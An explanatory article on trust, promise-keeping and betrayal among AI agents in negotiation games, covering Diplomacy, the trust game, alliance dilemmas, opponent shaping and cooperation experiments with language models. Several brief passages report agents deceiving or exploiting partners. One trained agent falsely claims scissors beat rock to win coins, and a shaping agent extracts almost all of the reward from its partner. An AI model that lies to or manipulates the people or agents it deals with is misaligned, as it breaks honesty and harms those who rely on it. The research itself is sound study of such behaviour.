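# Trust and Betrayal Among AI Agents in Multi-Player Negotiation Games

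## What is a negotiation game, and what does trust mean in it?

A negotiation game is a game in which players can do better by agreeing on what to do. Chess is not one, because whatever helps White hurts Black, so the two have nothing to bargain over. With three or more players, two can gain together at the expense of the others, which gives them a reason to talk. In many such games no rule makes players keep their promises, so each player has to judge whose promises to rely on. Computer scientists have been writing programs since the 1980s for one of these games, Diplomacy, a board game by Allan B. Calhamer. It has become a standard setting for studying how AI agents (programs that choose their own moves) make and break promises.

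### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and Turkey. The map is divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a player may keep one army or fleet for each centre they control, and the first player to control 18 wins. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. Once those are taken, a power grows mainly by taking centres from its neighbours. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw.

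Each turn begins with a discussion, usually 15 minutes long. Players may go off in twos and threes, spread rumours, lie, and even sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Then every player secretly writes an order for each of its units, and all seven reveal their orders simultaneously. Apart from the random assignment of countries, the game involves no luck, and the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the other six players are about to do.

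All units are equally strong, and only one can stand in a province, so a unit needs help to push past another. The rules call this help support. Suppose that in the spring Germany orders its army in Berlin into Silesia, an empty province, and Russia orders its army in Warsaw into the same place. The result is a standoff, or "bounce", in which both armies stay where they were and Silesia stays empty. But if Austria has an army in Bohemia, which also borders Silesia, and orders it to support the German move, Germany has a strength of two against one and takes the province.

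In doing this favour, Austria gives up the supporting unit's own move for the turn and helps a German army into a position next to Bohemia. The favour makes sense only if Austria gets something in return, so suppose Germany has promised that in the autumn its army in Silesia will support a second Austrian army, in Galicia, as it attacks Warsaw, a supply centre occupied by a Russian army. If Germany keeps its word, Austria attacks with two against one and gains the centre, but if Germany orders anything else, the attack is one against one and fails. Germany could also use the army that Austria helped, with support from Munich, to drive the Austrians out of Bohemia, which borders Vienna. Austria would learn of the change of plan only when everyone's orders were revealed, too late to alter its own.

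Lying of this kind is a normal part of play. Renegade Game Studios even illustrates a rule about blocked movement with a Russian player who promises to leave Prussia but orders the army there to hold, which stalls a whole German advance behind it.

### Talk that binds and talk that does not

Players call communication in Diplomacy "press". In the standard game, press Diplomacy, they talk freely in private. In no-press Diplomacy, they can't exchange messages and can show their intentions only through their moves. Restricted press allows only messages in a fixed formal language, which is easier for a program to handle than conversation. DAIDE, a software environment for Diplomacy programs, has 15 press levels, from silence to free text.

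The board works the same way in all of them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* that negotiation affects the game only if it leads players to choose different moves. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. Cheap talk can still be informative where players' interests coincide. In the example, Germany has good reason to tell Austria the truth about the spring, because a support order must name the exact move it supports and fails if the unit goes elsewhere. Germany has much less reason to be truthful about the autumn, when it will already have Silesia.

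An agreement here means a joint plan that two or more players have accepted. It is binding if the rules or the software prevent players from breaking it, and non-binding otherwise. Agreements in standard Diplomacy are non-binding, but some research has used a version in which they are binding, which changes what an experiment can show. The main example is the Diplomacy league that ran from 2017 to 2019 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between bargaining programs. The league used a software platform called BANDANA. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of an agent, and a ready-made program called D-Brane chose the moves. Agents could offer each other two kinds of deal: a commitment to give a particular order in a particular season, or a demilitarised zone that the parties agreed to keep out of. Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, describes an entry for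 the 2017 contest and notes that D-Brane always carried out the deals an agent had made, so no agent could profit by cheating another.

Betrayal could not occur in the league, so its results don't show how agents cope with it. They do show that removing betrayal is not enough to produce cooperation. *Challenges and Main Results of ANAC 2019* (Aydoğan et al.) describes the 2019 contest, in which four copies of each entrant first played against three copies of D-Brane that did not negotiate. None of the five entrants beat the non-negotiating D-Brane, which scored 15.15 to the best entrant's 14.75. In a second round, where the entrants played one another, an agent called Oslo A came out clearly ahead, with 6.68 against 5.56 for D-Brane. Oslo A asked other players to support the moves it was going to make anyway, but bugs in its code kept it from accepting their proposals, so it received help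 without giving any.

Aydoğan et al. attribute the general failure to the agents' short horizon. Two players can seldom both gain from a deal in the same turn, so one has to help first and wait for the other to return the favour, as Austria does in the example. Most entrants never proposed anything beyond the current turn. The organisers concluded that the task needed more time than competitors had, and discontinued the league.

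### How the programs choose

A Diplomacy player has between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders each turn, according to the estimate that Kramár and colleagues use, while a chess player has fewer than a hundred moves. No program can check every combination, so it has to learn which ones are worth considering. The agents in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) do this with a neural network that computes two functions. The policy gives the probability of each move in a position, and the value function estimates each player's prospects from that position.

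Both improve through reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and adjusts to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Anthony and colleagues first trained their networks to imitate human games. To choose its orders, an agent then sampled a handful of candidates from the policy, sampled what the other six players might do, and took the candidate with the best average value over those samples. The researchers trained the networks on these choices and on the results of the games, then repeated the cycle.

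A program can use the same two functions to estimate an agreement's value to a player. The player's no-deal value, which negotiation theorists call its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), is what it expects to get without an agreement. The program can estimate this by simulating the next turn without the deal, then simulate the turn again with both sides held to the deal's terms. The deal is worth having for that player if the second value is higher.

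A language-model agent instead uses a model that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. A surrounding program describes the position and the messages so far in words, then interprets the model's reply as a message or a set of orders. The model may never have been trained on the game, and it need not contain anything like an explicit value function. Some systems combine the two approaches, such as Cicero, which Meta built to play press Diplomacy with people.

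### Three things called trust

In studies of these agents, "trust" can mean a choice, a number or a statement. An agent can score high on one and low on another, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

The idea of trust as a choice comes from economics, in particular from the trust game, a two-player experiment that Joyce Berg and colleagues published in 1995. Xie, Chen and colleagues had language models play it in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024). The first player, the trustor, has $10 and sends any part of it, x, to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee may return as much or as little of the 3x as it likes. If it returns y, the trustor ends with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 3x − y. Together they have 10 + 2x, so the pair does best when the trustor sends everything. But a trustee that cares only about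 its own money returns nothing, and a trustor that expects this sends nothing. The trustor comes out ahead only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum. The amount sent measures trust because the trustor risks that money based on what it expects the trustee to do.

People in the human study that Xie and colleagues use for comparison sent $5.97 on average, and most of the characters that GPT-4 played sent more. The amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust, because a player may also send money out of generosity. A variant called the dictator game tests for this by removing the trustee's option to return anything. In another human study, people sent $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, a drop of $2.4. GPT-4 sent $6.9 and $6.3, a drop of $0.6. Xie and colleagues count this as human-like anticipation of a return. GPT-4's drop is in the same direction as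 the human one but a quarter of the size, and GPT-4 would have sent most of what it sent in the trust game even with no prospect of getting anything back.

In other experiments, agents must pay to check each other's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) uses a game in which four agents must assemble a password from answers to separate puzzles. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle for itself. Trust in this game means choosing not to check, which saves the coin but risks dying on a wrong password.

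The second meaning is a trust estimate, a number that an agent stores for each other player and updates during the game. *DipBlue* (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, 2015) describes a restricted-press Diplomacy agent of this type. It starts every other player at 1, lowers the number after attacks and betrayals, and raises it when a player keeps an agreement or leaves a nearby DipBlue unit alone. An attack lowers trust in an ally more than in a known enemy, so the agent reacts quickly when an ally turns against it. The number also affects how readily DipBlue grants that player's requests. Tan's Agent Madoff kept a similar score, adding 5 when another power supported it and subtracting 10 when one attacked. Because nobody in that league could break a deal, the score could only measure how friendly a power was, not how honest.

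An estimate and a choice are connected by what is at stake. Xie and colleagues also used a version of the trust game with fixed payoffs, which makes the connection easy to see. A trustor that declines to trust gets $10. If it trusts and the other player honours this, it gets $15. If the other player does not, it gets $8, and the other takes $22. Let p be the trustor's estimate of the chance that the other will honour its trust. Trusting pays on average when 15p + 8(1 − p) is more than 10, that is, when p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. In Diplomacy the $10 corresponds to the no-deal value, and the other two sums to a player's prospects if its partner keeps the agreement or breaks it:

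p > (no-deal value − value if betrayed) / (value if kept − value if betrayed)

Two agents with the same estimate of a partner can therefore both be right to choose differently if one has more to lose. The formula also leaves out anything beyond the current deal, such as the goodwill that accepting it might earn.

The third meaning of trust is what an agent says about whom it trusts when asked. Research on people's trust in AI already measures stated trust separately from behavior: participants in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) rated how much they trusted an AI system, and also decided how many of 100 points to send it in a trust game. The distinction is at least as necessary for language models, because a model's account of whom it trusts is poor evidence of how much money it will risk on them. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models after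 prosocial and after antisocial training. With no record of the other player, the antisocial version of the paper's main model sent more money than the original model did, even though it scored lower on a trust questionnaire. After antisocial training, OLMo, an open model, expected to get $13.2 back if it sent the full $10, but it sent an unfamiliar person only $1.1. After prosocial training it expected slightly less back, $12.6, but sent $3.4.

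### Why the number of players matters

The trust game has two players, while Diplomacy has seven. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can in principle find a strategy that guarantees it a certain result whatever its opponent does. With more players that guarantee disappears, because the others can combine against it. Anthony and colleagues give a small example in which France moves from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, against a single German army moving from Munich. Germany cannot stop France alone, because it is outnumbered two to one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, it cuts the French support, and neither army enters Burgundy.

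Third parties affect promises as well as battles. Suppose Germany had promised Russia to stay out of Silesia, then agreed with Austria to enter it. Germany can now keep one promise only by breaking the other, and if it enters Silesia, that agreement harms Russia, which had no part in it. Russia can also tempt Germany to betray Austria. During the autumn talks, it might offer to attack Galicia if Germany takes Bohemia, which would give Germany a new reason to break a promise that looked safe when the two made it.

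Other players can also punish a betrayal. If Germany betrays Austria, Italy or France may refuse to deal with Germany or may attack it. Kramár and colleagues found that agents gain much less from breaking agreements when others are ready to punish them for it. But outsiders have poor evidence that an agreement was broken, because they see everyone's orders but not the private promises. If Austria complains that Germany had agreed to support the attack on Warsaw, Italy has only Austria's word for it, which is also cheap talk.

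## Why do agents that learn only from their own rewards fail to form alliances?

Two players can gain by working together against a third, but agents trained only to win by ordinary reinforcement learning have not learned to form alliances in the simple games where researchers have tried this. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trace the failure to what they call an alliance dilemma, in which the pair gains if both members do their part, but each member may gain more, or risk less, by not doing its own.

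### The payoffs inside an alliance

To define the dilemma, Hughes and colleagues hold the third player's strategy fixed, which leaves a game between the other two. Each can cooperate, by doing its part in the alliance, or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The two face a dilemma when

R > P, R > S, and either T > R or P > S.

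Each player then prefers joint cooperation to joint defection and to being exploited, but still has a reason to defect. The reason is greed if exploiting a cooperative partner earns a higher reward than cooperating with it (T > R), and fear if a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too (P > S). In the Diplomacy example, Germany's interest in Bohemia is greed, and Austria's worry about that interest is fear. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma strict if 2R > T + S as well, meaning the pair does better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

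To find out how common such dilemmas are, they generated 1,000 random three-player games. Each player had two actions, the rules treated all three alike, and the payoffs added up to the same total. In each game they tried 11 strategies for a "stubborn" third player that never adapts, ranging from always taking one action to always taking the other. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one of these strategies put the other two players in an alliance dilemma, and 12 per cent of those dilemmas were strict. They arose more often when the stubborn player was more predictable. These games are tiny, so the percentage can't be applied to Diplomacy, but the result shows that alliance dilemmas arise even in games that weren't designed to produce them.

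### Two games against a stubborn player

Two games from this family are simple enough to work through by hand. In both, three players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1/3 if they all choose the same side. If one player's choice differs from the other two, the payoffs depend on the game. In Matching, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, that player gets 1 and the other two get nothing.

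Suppose the stubborn player always chooses heads. In Matching, the other two cooperate by both choosing tails, which leaves the stubborn player with nothing. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by choosing heads, which keeps the stubborn player from being the odd one out. The payoffs to the two learners follow from the rules:

| | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
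| Defect while the partner cooperates (T) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cooperate while the partner defects (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect (P) | 1/3 | 0 |

Matching is a dilemma of fear, because a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner but loses outright by cooperating (choosing tails) alone. If the partner chooses tails with probability x, then tails earns x/2 on average, and heads earns x/2 + (1 − x)/3. Heads is therefore better unless the partner is certain to choose tails. Hughes and colleagues found that learners ended up choosing heads unless they started at the optimal policies. Each learner and the stubborn player then got 1/3. If both learners had chosen tails, they would have got 1/2 each and the stubborn player nothing.

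Odd One Out is a dilemma of greed. If the partner chooses heads with probability x, heads earns x/3 and tails earns x, so both agents drift towards tails. Once both choose tails, the stubborn player is the odd one out and takes everything, so learning tends to leave the pair with zero. They could do better than the 1/3 in the table by sometimes letting one of them win. If each chooses heads with probability h, independently of the other, their joint payoff is 2h²/3 + 2h(1 − h). This is highest at h = 3/4, where each gets 3/8 on average.

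At every step, each learner responds correctly to the other's current behavior. But neither takes into account that the other is also learning, or that its own choices affect what the other learns.

### The Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, in their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give a chip of its own colour to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, nobody has any chips of their own colour left, and the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, which tied players share.

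Only the chips a player has received count at the end. If all three players always discard their chips, they finish with none and each gets a reward of 1/3. If two players give all their chips to each other, each finishes with five and gets 1/2. But a gift never adds to the giver's own total, so each would like to receive the other's chips and discard its own.

The researchers trained three agents together, using neural networks with memory of the game so far, and repeated the training ten times. At first the agents gave some chips away because their moves were still close to random. At this stage, giving a chip did not change an agent's chance of receiving one, so it only strengthened a rival. The agents soon learned to discard chips instead, gifts fell to zero, and the games ended in three-way draws.

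The researchers then replaced the second agent with a bot that copied the first agent's moves, returning gifts for gifts and discards for discards. The first agent learned to give, and the pair finished in a two-way draw. The learning method was the same, so the agent could clearly benefit from a partner that returned favours. But three agents that all started from scratch never learned to return each other's favours.

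### Learning to sign contracts

To remedy this, Hughes and colleagues propose letting agents make contracts. At each step, an agent can offer a contract that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents make matching offers, the software forces both to carry out the actions. The agents learn which contracts to sign from the result of the game, just as they learn their moves.

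When two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently reached a two-way draw and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. Rewards fluctuated during training, but the agents signed more and more contracts and discarded fewer chips. In 50 test games, the players who had signed more gifting contracts ended with more chips, though this is nearly automatic, since an exchange of gifts gives each signatory a chip.

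These contracts were binding, as were the deals that failed to bring cooperation in the BANDANA league, but swapping one chip for another is far simpler than exchanging favours a turn apart. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, a survey of their group's work at DeepMind, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) also report that reinforcement learners formed coalitions and shared the gains fairly once they had a mechanism for negotiating teams.

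Hughes and colleagues then penalized agents for breaking contracts instead of forcing them to comply. After signing, an agent had six steps to do what it had promised, and it lost 1 point if it failed, twice the reward for a two-way draw. This was harder to learn because agents move almost at random early in training and so break most of their contracts. They learn that signing leads to penalties and stop signing before they are able to keep a promise. To get around this, the researchers used a "trembling hand" during training, in which the software picked a random contract for two free agents and made each of them offer it with a probability of at least one half. Because agents then had to sign occasionally, they could learn that keeping a contract avoids the penalty.

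With this help, the agents first signed contracts not to give each other anything, which matched what they were already doing. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and competed to form two-player alliances. They gave less than under binding contracts, probably because they sometimes broke the contracts, which left some of the greed and fear in place. The penalty came from software that always detected who had broken a contract, whereas in Diplomacy the players have to do any punishing themselves.

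### Taking the partner's learning into account

The copy bot got its partner to cooperate without a contract by making its own gifts depend on the partner's. In opponent shaping, an agent learns on its own to influence its partner this way. Its learning rule accounts for how its moves change what the partner learns.

The idea comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, who named their method LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable settings of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the rewards each can expect. An ordinary, or "naive", learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

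V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent is about to make to increase its own reward V₂. That change depends on θ₁. If the first agent answers defection with defection, the second will find that cooperating pays, and LOLA counts this as a benefit to the first.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which both greed and fear can lead players to defect. Naive learners learned to defect against each other. Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

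LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner about to take one ordinary learning step, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behavior, because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA also needs the partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them based on the partner's moves, and its calculations take too much compute for large networks.

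### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to get a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent could expect on average in that position. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage Aₜ at time t with

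A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …) · Bₜ,

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage, β sets the weight of the extra term, and γ, a number just below 1, makes older rounds count for less. The bracket is positive if the agent has recently done well and negative if it has done badly.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a concession would lose the agent 0.5 and gain its partner 1. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, the extra term is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81) × 1, or about 1.54. Subtracting the agent's 0.5 loss leaves a total of +1.04, so training makes the concession more likely, even though it brings the agent no immediate gain. If both advantages were −1 instead, the total is −2.04, and training makes the concession less likely. The agent therefore learns to make such concessions only when recent rounds have gone well for it.

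The method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and is more likely to choose actions it expects to be more rewarding. During training it also needs the partner's advantages, which a real rival would have little reason to share. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The term therefore leaves stable cooperation intact, but it also does nothing to move agents out of mutual defection once they have settled into it.

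In the negotiation game used to test Advantage Alignment, agents cannot make promises. Two agents divide items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both know the values. They bid between 0 and 5 for each item at the same time, and if their bids total more than 5, they share the item in proportion to the bids. With one item of each kind, two agents that bid 5 for everything get 3 each, while two that leave each item to whoever values it more get 5 each. Agents trained by a standard method bid high for everything. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated, but the standard agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents started with high bids, gradually began to accommodate each other, and were not exploited by an opponent that always bid the maximum. However, training was unstable, and the researchers used the best version of each agent from the run rather than the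 last.

### Language models trained on the same dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own rewards in three two-player games. Every model became greedy in every game, even though the models had already been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation.

One of the games, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. In each round, both players privately receive a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values them at 1. Neither knows who has the winning hand unless they tell each other. Each sends one message, then both propose how many coins to keep. After training, the models reported their hands honestly, so they knew who valued the coins more, but each still claimed all of them.

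Piche and colleagues compared these greedy agents with others trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and with Advantage Alignment agents. The figures are average rewards per round:

| Training | Paired with its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

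Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but were much better protected against exploitation. They still took advantage of the unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. In another test, the researchers trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against a fixed partner. The new agent learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but it learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

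The method failed in two of the eight training runs, where the agents ended up greedy. It also failed in all three runs that used the same settings on OLMo, a model from another family.

An agent that can influence its partner's learning can also use this influence against it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), one small language model shaped another's learning over a series of games. The shaper updated its policy only at the end of the series, while its partner updated after each game. The shaper did not need access to its partner's internals, but it relied on the partner continuing to learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, compared with 1 each for two ordinary learners. Shaping led to cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is also the best outcome for the shaper and neither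 player gains by exploiting the other. Both players got 3.96 there, compared with 1.30 for ordinary learners.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped the special learning rule. They trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half the time against other learners and half the time against fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents weren't told whom they were facing, so they had to infer it and adapt during the game. An adaptable agent is open to extortion, because a partner can pressure it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two adaptable agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating fully. Agents that knew who their opponent was, or that trained only against other learners, ended up defecting. The method makes no assumption about how the partner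 learns, but it needs varied training partners. The random strategies may have served partly the same purpose as the copy bot in Gifting, by giving the agents partners that responded to what they did.

### More than two players

LOLA's derivation extends to any number of players, but the results above all come from two-player games, where an agent never has to choose an ally. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping in four games with three to five players. Its main method, SHAPER, assumes only that the other players keep learning while it observes them. A single shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total reward, but this benefit shrank as the number of players grew. In the three-player games, the shaper exploited the others. Several shapers together did no better where success required a majority to cooperate. Two shapers coordinated in a group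 of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but not in larger groups.

Duque and colleagues had more success with seven players in Commons Harvest, a game in which agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Their best agent scored 1.63, while no alternative scored above 0.94. It did this by guarding a bush, eating from it with some restraint and firing at any player that came close. Agents that gave more weight to the other players' interests shared the apples better, but greedy outsiders could exploit them.

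The many-player formula gives little reason to expect agents to form alliances, even if they learn to guard a bush. It replaces the partner's advantage Bₜ with the sum of all the other players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does the same when it applies the method to investment. The sum makes sense when all the players can gain together by looking after the apples. In Diplomacy or Gifting, the players compete for a fixed prize, so the others' advantages add up to exactly minus the agent's own. A move that helps Austria at Russia's expense then counts the same as one that helps Russia at Austria's. To form an alliance, the agent would have to give one player's interests more weight than another's, and the formula has no term for choosing which player to favor.

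## Does accepting an agreement without immediate gain bring more cooperation later?

Accepting an agreement without immediate gain can bring more cooperation later if it makes the partner likely enough to cooperate and the two still have enough turns left. Experiments with language models broadly fit this. Agents cooperate far more with a partner they will meet again than in a single encounter, and less when partners keep changing. The effect of a single acceptance is harder to determine, because most studies either change the rules for everyone or observe players who choose when to be accommodating.

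### When accepting should pay

Suppose that accepting an agreement costs an agent c now, as when Austria uses its army in Bohemia to help Germany into Silesia and gives up that army's own move. Let p be the amount by which accepting raises the chance of lasting cooperation, b the value of that cooperation in each later turn, and d the probability, after each turn, that the game goes on. The next turn happens with probability d, the one after it with probability d², and so on. Lasting cooperation is therefore worth, on average,

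d·b + d²·b + d³·b + … = d·b/(1 − d).

Accepting raises the chance of getting this by p, so it pays when

p·d·b/(1 − d) > c.

If c = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0.8, lasting cooperation is worth 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. Raising the chance of it by 0.6 brings 1.2 on average, which outweighs the immediate loss of 1 from accepting, while raising it by 0.4 brings only 0.8. Accepting breaks even when it raises the chance by p = 0.5.

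Here p is the increase in the partner's chance of cooperating due to the favour, not the overall chance. If Germany would cooperate with probability 0.7 anyway, and with probability 0.8 after Austria's favour, then p is only 0.1, and Austria gives up 1 for an expected gain of 0.2. A partner who is already friendly can therefore be a poor choice for such a favour. If a partner never reciprocates, p is zero, and accepting is not worthwhile for any value of b or d.

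The result also depends heavily on d. At d = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 4.5, and accepting produces a net gain on average if p is above about 0.22. At d = 0.5, lasting cooperation is worth only 0.5, so accepting produces a net loss even if it is certain to secure the partner's cooperation.

### When the end is in sight

If both players know that exactly n turns remain after this one, accepting brings a later gain of at most p·n·b, which is zero on the last turn. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.5, that gain can make up for an immediate loss of 1 only if at least four turns remain.

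A known end can do more damage than this, because players can reason backwards from it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove this for a donation game, in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost to give another player a larger benefit. In the last round, a self-interested donor gains nothing by giving, so it keeps its money. Giving in the round before would not be rewarded in the last round, so the donor keeps its money then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In their experiments with a known end, language models trained to reason at length before answering mostly refused to give, even when players could share information about one another. Some ordinary chat models kept giving at high rates.

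People don't fully follow the backward reasoning either. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) cites a repeated trust game experiment by Cochard and colleagues in which both trust and the share returned rose over the rounds. Trust often drops suddenly as the end of such games approaches.

The same problem arises in *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant of Diplomacy that Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) designed to end after a fixed number of years. Each year, players score a point for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of units, so they do best by disarming, provided nobody attacks. For a simplified map with six or more players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that a plan to disarm together can be stable, because the others can retaliate against anyone who breaks it. The exception is a plan to disarm with two years left, when one player can profit by seizing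 undefended centres because the game will end before the others can respond.

Standard Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but a partnership can end long before the game does. If Germany holds 17 centres and needs one more to win, it has little use for Austria's goodwill next year. The chance that the partnership will continue matters more to Austria than the number of turns left, and that chance can be low even when many turns remain.

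### The same partner or a new one each time

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of these conditions for language models in *CoopEval*. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to earn as many points as possible in four games where a player gives up points by cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Some agents played a game once. Others played it repeatedly with the same partners, or met new partners every round and saw a record of what each had done in the last three rounds. In the repeated versions, the chance of another round was 0.8, as in the worked example.

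In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the partner does. But each player scores 1 point more per round when both cooperate than when both defect. With d = 0.8, lasting cooperation is worth 4 points, so cooperating first raises a player's expected score if it makes lasting cooperation more likely by over 25 percentage points.

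In the public goods game, each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, each gets it. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to go slightly below the other. The trust game was a version in which both players choose at once. The average payoffs were:

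| Game | All defect | Played once | Same partners | New partners, with record | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.10 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.12 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 8.00 | 10 |

Averaged over the four games, agents that played once got 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Repeated play with the same partners raised this to 59 per cent. When partners changed, agents got 32 per cent, or 23 per cent if a partner's record also covered what that partner's earlier partners had done. Agents got 80 per cent with contracts that attached payments to each player's actions, but the software enforced the terms.

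Changing partners weakens the case for accepting because the player who receives the favour is not the one who can return it. The return has to come from strangers who see a player's record and choose to reward cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did this poorly. They punished a bad record, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against players who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record. That comparison is not quite fair to the cooperators, since only players in the first round have no record, and by later rounds some agents had already met defectors. Even so, the models did not reward a good record in the way the theory requires.

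The models also did not respond to the likelihood of future rounds as the formula predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9. This made little difference with a fixed partner. With changing partners, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as another round became more likely, although any change should have been an increase.

A simulation by Tewolde and colleagues also suggests that willingness to cooperate benefits agents when partners stay the same. In the simulation, users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. With fixed partners, the population's share of the possible gain rose from 59 to 99 per cent. When agents played only once, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent. Models that sustained cooperation thus outcompeted the others in repeated play but died out in single games. The models differ in many ways besides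 their readiness to cooperate, however, so the simulation can't isolate the effect of making the first concession.

### Giving to strangers

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had twelve copies of a language model play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, a donor could give any share of its units to a recipient, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could be repaid only by other agents that learned of its generosity. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

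After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and then the game began again. It ran for ten generations in all. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play, so they could not reason backwards from the end. Over the generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average because they gave more. Agents based on GPT-4o gave less and less, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

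Even Claude's success varied between runs. Cooperation grew in three of its five runs, where the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources. It failed to develop in the other two, where the first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society of agents may need a minimum of early generosity to avoid ending up in mutual defection.

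This looks like evidence that early concessions bring later cooperation, but it rests on five runs, and nobody controlled how generous the first generation was. The strategies that gave more at the start may also have been better at withholding gifts from free riders. Vallinder and Hughes also raise the possibility that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, while GPT-4o tends to make it less generous. Claude's giving would then rise over the generations even if generosity brought no benefit. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition to address this problem, but its agents trade in a market whose rules they do not know, so it does not resolve the question for the donor game.

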